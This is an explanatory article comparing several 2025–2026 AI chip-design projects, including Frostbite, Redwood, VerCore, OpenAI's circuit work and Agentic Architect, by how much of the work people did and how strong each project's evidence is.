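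ITBear reports that Architect Labs expects to use established test suites such as SPEC and PARSEC in the coming months. It wants to compare Frostbite with bigger out-of-order processors, and larger grids of tiles with multicore processors that have large caches. It also plans to release an early operating system. These plans address the main objections to the first test, including that it compared Frostbite with a modest processor and used small programs.

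They will also need rewritten programs or a new compiler. PARSEC will be especially difficult, because many of its programs divide their work among threads that share memory, which has no direct equivalent in an interaction net. If the agents rewrite the programs, outsiders will need to check that the new versions do the same work as the originals. A compiler would be a stricter test, because it would have to handle programs written without Frostbite in mind.

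Only manufactured chips can show how much power Frostbite draws, how fast its clock can run, and how much both vary from chip to chip. Architect Labs accepts this and, according to Faisal, says that matching its figures to real silicon would take several tapeouts, which it plans to do. In a tapeout, a company sends a finished layout to the factory. One may not be enough because the first chip is likely to reveal errors in the models used to predict power and speed. Engineers would then correct the models and check their new predictions against a second chip.

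According to 快科技's summary, the AI went through the whole design process in less than five months. A factory usually needs several months to make a batch of 7-nanometre chips, so making each batch could take about as long as the design did.

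## How much people did in other AI-designed chips

Several other projects used AI to design chips, or parts of chips, in 2025 and 2026. People did a different share of the work in each, so comparing these projects with Frostbite shows which parts of its division of labour are unusual.

### Redwood, built from a specification by two architects

On 27 August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote the specification. Architect Labs says its AI system then produced all of the RTL, test environments, formal checks, firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip), drivers and kernels in under two weeks.

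How much the architects contributed depends on how detailed their specification was. They could have specified only a grid of units that multiply matrices. They could also have fixed the number of units, the size of each memory and the width of every link, leaving the AI system mainly to turn their decisions into code. The two weeks seem to cover only the AI system's work, so the architects may have spent longer on the specification beforehand.

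The architects may also have revised the specification along the way. According to the company, any change to it leads to new, fully checked hardware within 48 hours, apart from whole-chip runs that depend on the speed of the design software. Two weeks would allow about seven rounds of changes. Each time the architects revised the specification after seeing the results, they would have contributed to the design without writing any RTL.

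The performance figures for Redwood mix measurements with projections.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| A version called Redwood Nano runs language models at 250 MHz | measured on an FPGA |
| Speed and power of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano | measured on the product |
| Redwood has 1.75 times the Jetson's throughput | projected for a Samsung 8-nanometre process |
| Redwood draws 1.9 times less power | projected for the same process |
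| Redwood has 3.4 times the performance per watt | calculated from the two projections |

The FPGA run is good evidence that the circuits work, since a serious arithmetic error would probably have made a language model's output nonsense. The company also reports that the first RTL it moved to the FPGA contained no bugs, though this can only mean that nobody found any.

An FPGA can also show how many clock ticks a task takes, but a faster clock does not always speed up the task in proportion. For example, a language model with 2 billion one-byte parameters takes up 2 gigabytes, and the chip has to read nearly all of it from memory to produce one fragment of a word for a single user. If the memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 50 fragments a second, however fast its circuits are. If the chip produced 20 a second at 250 MHz, scaling by clock speed alone would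 predict 80 at 1 GHz, but the memory would limit it to 50. Architect Labs' projections therefore depend on its assumptions about memory, clock speed and power, as well as on the FPGA measurements. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

### Verkor's processor and its 219-word specification

In March 2026, Verkor.io, another chip startup, reported that its agent, Design Conductor, had designed a processor core called VerCore in 12 hours without human help. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) includes the whole document that people gave the agent.

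Its 219 words require the core to run a basic version of the existing RISC-V instruction set and to start one instruction at a time in program order. They divide the work on each instruction into five stages, specify how to build the registers, and name the software for the layout. They also set targets of a 1.6 GHz clock speed, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a small standard test program.

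The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote the RTL and a test for each module. Next it ran programs on the complete core, VerCore, and compared every result with that of Spike, an established simulator of RISC-V processors. One comparison exposed a fault in how VerCore handled jumps. When a program jumps, the core has already fetched the instruction that follows the jump and must discard it. VerCore executed that instruction instead and wrote a wrong value into a register. The agent found the mismatch in a recording of the circuit's signals, traced it to the logic that should have cancelled the instruction, and fixed the fault.

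The agent also completed final layouts for several versions. A jump or branch took two clock cycles in some and one in others. The one-cycle design needs a longer chain of logic within each cycle, which could have forced a slower clock, but the layout showed that it was fast enough to be worthwhile. Full layouts are practical for such a small core. VerCore takes up about 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches, and a Frostbite quad with its memories is about 280 times as large.

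The fastest version reached 1.48 GHz and a CoreMark score of 3,261, roughly the same as a low-cost Intel Celeron processor from 2011. These figures come from calculations. The layout uses ASAP7, a set of design rules that universities use for teaching and research. The rules are for a realistic but fictional 7-nanometre process, so a company that wanted to manufacture VerCore would have to repeat the layout with a real factory's rules. The paper's title describes the core as Linux-capable, but the requirements include neither interrupts nor memory protection, which Linux normally relies on, and the test programs named in the paper are much smaller than an operating system.

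People contributed more to Design Conductor's 12-hour run than the 219-word document they gave it. Krishna and colleagues found that the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor without the document's limit on cycles per instruction. They must have learned this from other runs, so the document includes lessons from designs that turned out badly. The team decided when to stop the agent. Design Conductor also has a built-in knowledge base about chip design, whose contents are proprietary.

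The agent made mistakes that an experienced engineer would probably have avoided. It once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit, as if the RTL were a program that runs line by line. Another time, when the core missed its target speed, the agent began a major redesign before looking for a simpler cause. It eventually corrected such errors using timing reports from the layout software. Krishna and colleagues, whose company sells autonomous chip design, conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide systems like theirs.

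Using an existing instruction set saved work and made the checks much stronger. Spike's developers did not work on VerCore, so a misunderstanding by the agent was unlikely to appear in both. Frostbite has a new instruction set, so no outside simulator existed for it. The agents instead compared its circuits with Arcmodel, which came from the same project.

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) describes an agent that split a RISC-V-like processor into parts and wrote the code and tests, while engineers guided it, especially in debugging and synthesis. A few months later, Verkor's agent handled debugging and synthesis itself.

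Automatic processor design also predates such agents. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a method that generated a RISC-V core of more than 4 million logic gates in about five hours. Its developers sent the chip to a manufacturer in December 2021. The five hours exclude the rest of the chip and the layout, so they are not directly comparable with Verkor's twelve hours.

### OpenAI's changes to existing circuits

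On 18 November 2026, the day Architect Labs announced Frostbite, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The post covers OpenAI's AI chip, Jalapeño, and work on AMD processors. OpenAI also had its models improve existing RISC-V cores and design one from a specification.

On Jalapeño, the models improved circuits inside a chip that engineers were already designing. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, says that OpenAI began using GPT-4o, then an ordinary chatbot model, in early 2025. The models proposed changes to circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that, together, the changes cut the area of the logic gates by about 13% in the unit that handles lists of numbers and about 10% in the unit that multiplies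 matrices.

Engineers confirmed the improvements by testing the finished silicon, a test that Frostbite, Redwood and VerCore have not passed. A working chip shows that the new circuits calculate correctly at the required speed. The area savings still depend on a comparison with circuits that OpenAI decided not to manufacture, and they apply only to parts of the chip. For example, if the gates in the matrix unit took up a fifth of Jalapeño, shrinking them by 10% would save 2% of the chip's area.

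It is harder to tell who designed the rest. OpenAI developed Jalapeño with Broadcom, a large chip company, and called it a "blank-slate design" in June 2026. In August, OpenAI said that earlier models had helped its team design the chip and get the first samples running. The companies reached tapeout in nine months, compared with the usual 18 to 24. Tom's Hardware said it was unclear how much they had used AI to define and develop the chip, and noted that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier designs. The short schedule is therefore weak evidence about what the models can do.

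For AMD, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in a flagship graphics processor. 凤凰网 reports that this improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%, even though engineers had already heavily optimised the blocks. OpenAI compares this to making a year of normal progress in less than five months. AMD also confirmed gains of less than 10% in parts of its next flagship CPU.

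AMD has put some of the changes into chips it recently sent for manufacture. An error could cost AMD a great deal of money, so its decision to use the changes is better evidence of their quality than a percentage. The task was also easier to check than Frostbite's, because when a model rewrites a working block, software can often prove that the new circuit always gives the same results as the old one. Frostbite had no older version suitable for such a comparison.

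### Agentic Architect and the value of a good starting point

Companies have little reason to study how much their results depend on human choices. Blasberg, Kypriotis and Skarlatos of Carnegie Mellon University did study this in *Agentic Architect* (2026). They built a system that evolves parts of a processor.

Their system starts from an existing design, written as code for ChampSim, a processor simulator. A language model rewrites the code, and the system checks that the new version compiles. ChampSim then runs it on traces, which are recordings of what real programs did. A formula turns the results into a single score, and the system builds on the best versions. Each run lasted 100 rounds and cost $4 to $65, depending on the model.

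The researchers tried this on three parts. A cache replacement policy decides what a full cache should discard. A prefetcher fetches data from memory before the program asks for it. A branch predictor guesses which way a program will go at its next decision so that the core can start work early. The scores below give the processor's speed on 11 traces relative to its speed with a simple older method or with no prefetcher.

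| Part | Starting design | Evolved design | Gain over the starting design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache replacement | 1.056 | 1.062 | 0.6% |
| Prefetcher | 1.59 | 1.76 | 11% |
| Branch predictor | 1.085 | 1.100 | 1.4% |

The paper gives the prefetcher's gain as 17%, which is the difference between the two scores, but the processor runs only 11% faster.

In each case, people chose the starting design, the scoring formula, the traces for the search and the prompt. Blasberg and colleagues changed several of these to see how much they mattered.

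The starting design had the clearest effect. The search reached a score of 1.062 when it started from Mockingjay, a strong cache policy that people had developed, but at most 1.053 when it started from SHiP, an older policy that scores 1.049. Even after a hundred rounds of AI changes, the weaker design still scored below the unchanged Mockingjay. If this holds for whole processors, the choice of interaction nets limited how good Frostbite could become, however well the agents revised it later. But the experiment compared only two starting designs for one small part of a processor, and a longer search or a newer model might have overcome this limit.

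For caches, the score was the number of instructions per clock cycle times 10,000, minus the number of cache misses (requests the cache could not answer) divided by 1,000. An extra 0.01 instructions per cycle therefore made up for 100,000 more misses. The formula had no penalty for size, and the evolved cache policy needs 783 KB of storage to keep track of a 2 MB cache, while Mockingjay needs 168 KB. An engineer would have to decide whether a 0.6% gain in speed justified the extra storage, or whether a larger cache would have been a better use of the space. Architect Labs scored Frostbite on performance per watt, which discourages adding memory for a small gain in speed, because memory draws power.

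The choice of traces affected how well the results carried over to other programs. The prefetcher was found using only three traces, but it scored slightly higher on the other eight (1.77) than on those three (1.74). The cache policy scored 1.13 on the five traces used in its search and only 1.004 on the other six, many of which gain little from any change in cache policy. A gap between tuned and unseen programs, like the one in Frostbite's results, can therefore arise partly because the unseen programs have less room to improve.

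The researchers also compared a prompt that named published techniques with a shorter one that did not. The shorter prompt did slightly better, scoring 1.053 against 1.049 for caches and 1.100 against 1.096 for branch prediction. Naming techniques seems to have kept the model close to known designs and led it to write code so slow that 61% of the cache simulations ran out of time. This somewhat supports Architect Labs' decision not to give its agents an architecture, but the effect is small, and the best cache policy and the best prefetcher both came from the longer prompt. Even the shorter prompt included some human advice, such as a remark that one particular signal was underused.

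Blasberg and colleagues examined the evolved designs and found that nearly every component was already known and only the combinations were new. Starting from a simple branch predictor, the model arrived at two more advanced published designs and combined them. The paper calls this independent rediscovery, but both designs were probably described in the model's training text. Frostbite's work stealing is a similar case.

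*ArchAgent*, the project on cache rules, also used ChampSim. Its AI system could have rewritten any file in the simulator, but the developers limited it to cache replacement. This human decision about the architecture ruled out most possible changes before the search began.

### Levels of autonomy

In the preface to *Architecture 2.0*, Janapa Reddi mentions levels of autonomy for AI in processor design and credits them to a 2025 article that he wrote with Amir Yazdanbakhsh. The textbook itself has a section titled "Autonomy Is Earned, Not Declared". A simple scale for comparing these projects, which is not the one in the 2025 article, looks at the largest decision that people left to the agent:

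1. People decide what a part of the chip does and how it connects to the rest, and the agent improves the inside of that part.
2. People specify a whole chip or core, and the agent turns the specification into circuits.
3. People set a goal and choose the tests, and the agent decides what kind of machine to build.
4. The agent also decides what is worth building.

Agentic Architect and OpenAI's work on the Jalapeño and AMD circuits are at level 1, because people had already decided what each circuit was for. Redwood and VerCore are at level 2. VerCore's specification is short, but it names the instruction set and the five stages, which are the main architectural decisions for that kind of core. Frostbite is at level 3 if Architect Labs' account is right. If an engineer suggested interaction nets, it would be closer to level 2, although the agents would still have had to work out the instruction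 set and most of the design. None of the projects is at level 4.

The projects with the most autonomy have the weakest physical evidence. OpenAI has tested its level 1 changes in finished chips, Redwood has run on an FPGA, and Frostbite has only models, simulations and a layout. This is partly because a new architecture takes longer to reach silicon than a smaller multiplier does. But if autonomy should depend on proven results, there is more evidence to justify the small share of the work given to OpenAI's models than the large share given to Frostbite's agents.

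The scale also doesn't show how much an agent is helped by the tools and setup it is given. *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents as computer architects, measures this by taking help away. In one setting, the agent receives a simulator's source code and must set up its own experiments. A similar test of Architect Labs' system could show how well its agents would have done without the company's specification language or other prepared tools.

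### The projects compared

The table follows each project's own account of who did the work. "Architecture" means the instruction set and the main parts of the chip, and "detailed design" means how each part is organised internally. "None" means the project did not include that stage.

| Project | Goal and tests | Architecture | Detailed design | RTL | Verification | Layout | Most advanced test |
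|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | human | human | unclear | agent | agent | unclear | FPGA |
| VerCore | human | human | agent | agent | agent | agent | simulation and layout |
| Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits | human | unclear | human and agent | human and agent | unclear | unclear | finished silicon |
| AMD blocks | human | human | unclear | human, then agent | unclear | unclear | some sent for manufacture |
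| Agentic Architect | human | human | human, then agent | none | none | none | simulation |
| Frostbite | human | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent | simulation and layout |

Frostbite is the only project in which agents are said to have chosen the architecture, so the other projects offer no support for that claim. VerCore's agent went from a specification to a finished layout eight months before Frostbite, which makes Architect Labs' account of the later stages more believable, although Frostbite is a much larger design and harder to check.

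The performance figures can't be ranked because each comes from a different kind of comparison. Frostbite's 4.59 times comes from comparing a new design with a modest core, and Redwood's 3.4 times from comparing a projection with a product. AMD's 14% may well have been the hardest to achieve, because it is a gain over circuits that experts had already refined.

Most of these accounts come from companies that want to sell AI design services or AI models. They have a reason to publish their successes and not their failures, so the table cannot show how often such projects work. They also have a reason to play down human help. When a company reports such help anyway, as Verkor did with the limit on cycles per instruction, there is little cause to doubt it, so the "human" entries are fairly safe. The "agent" entries are less certain because they may leave out suggestions, corrections and discarded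 runs. Verkor says it will publish VerCore's RTL and the scripts for rebuilding its layout. Others could then rebuild the chip but not rerun Design Conductor, the agent that designed it, because it remains proprietary. Blasberg and colleagues plan to release their whole system, so others could repeat the searches in Agentic Architect with the same human input and see how often they succeed.
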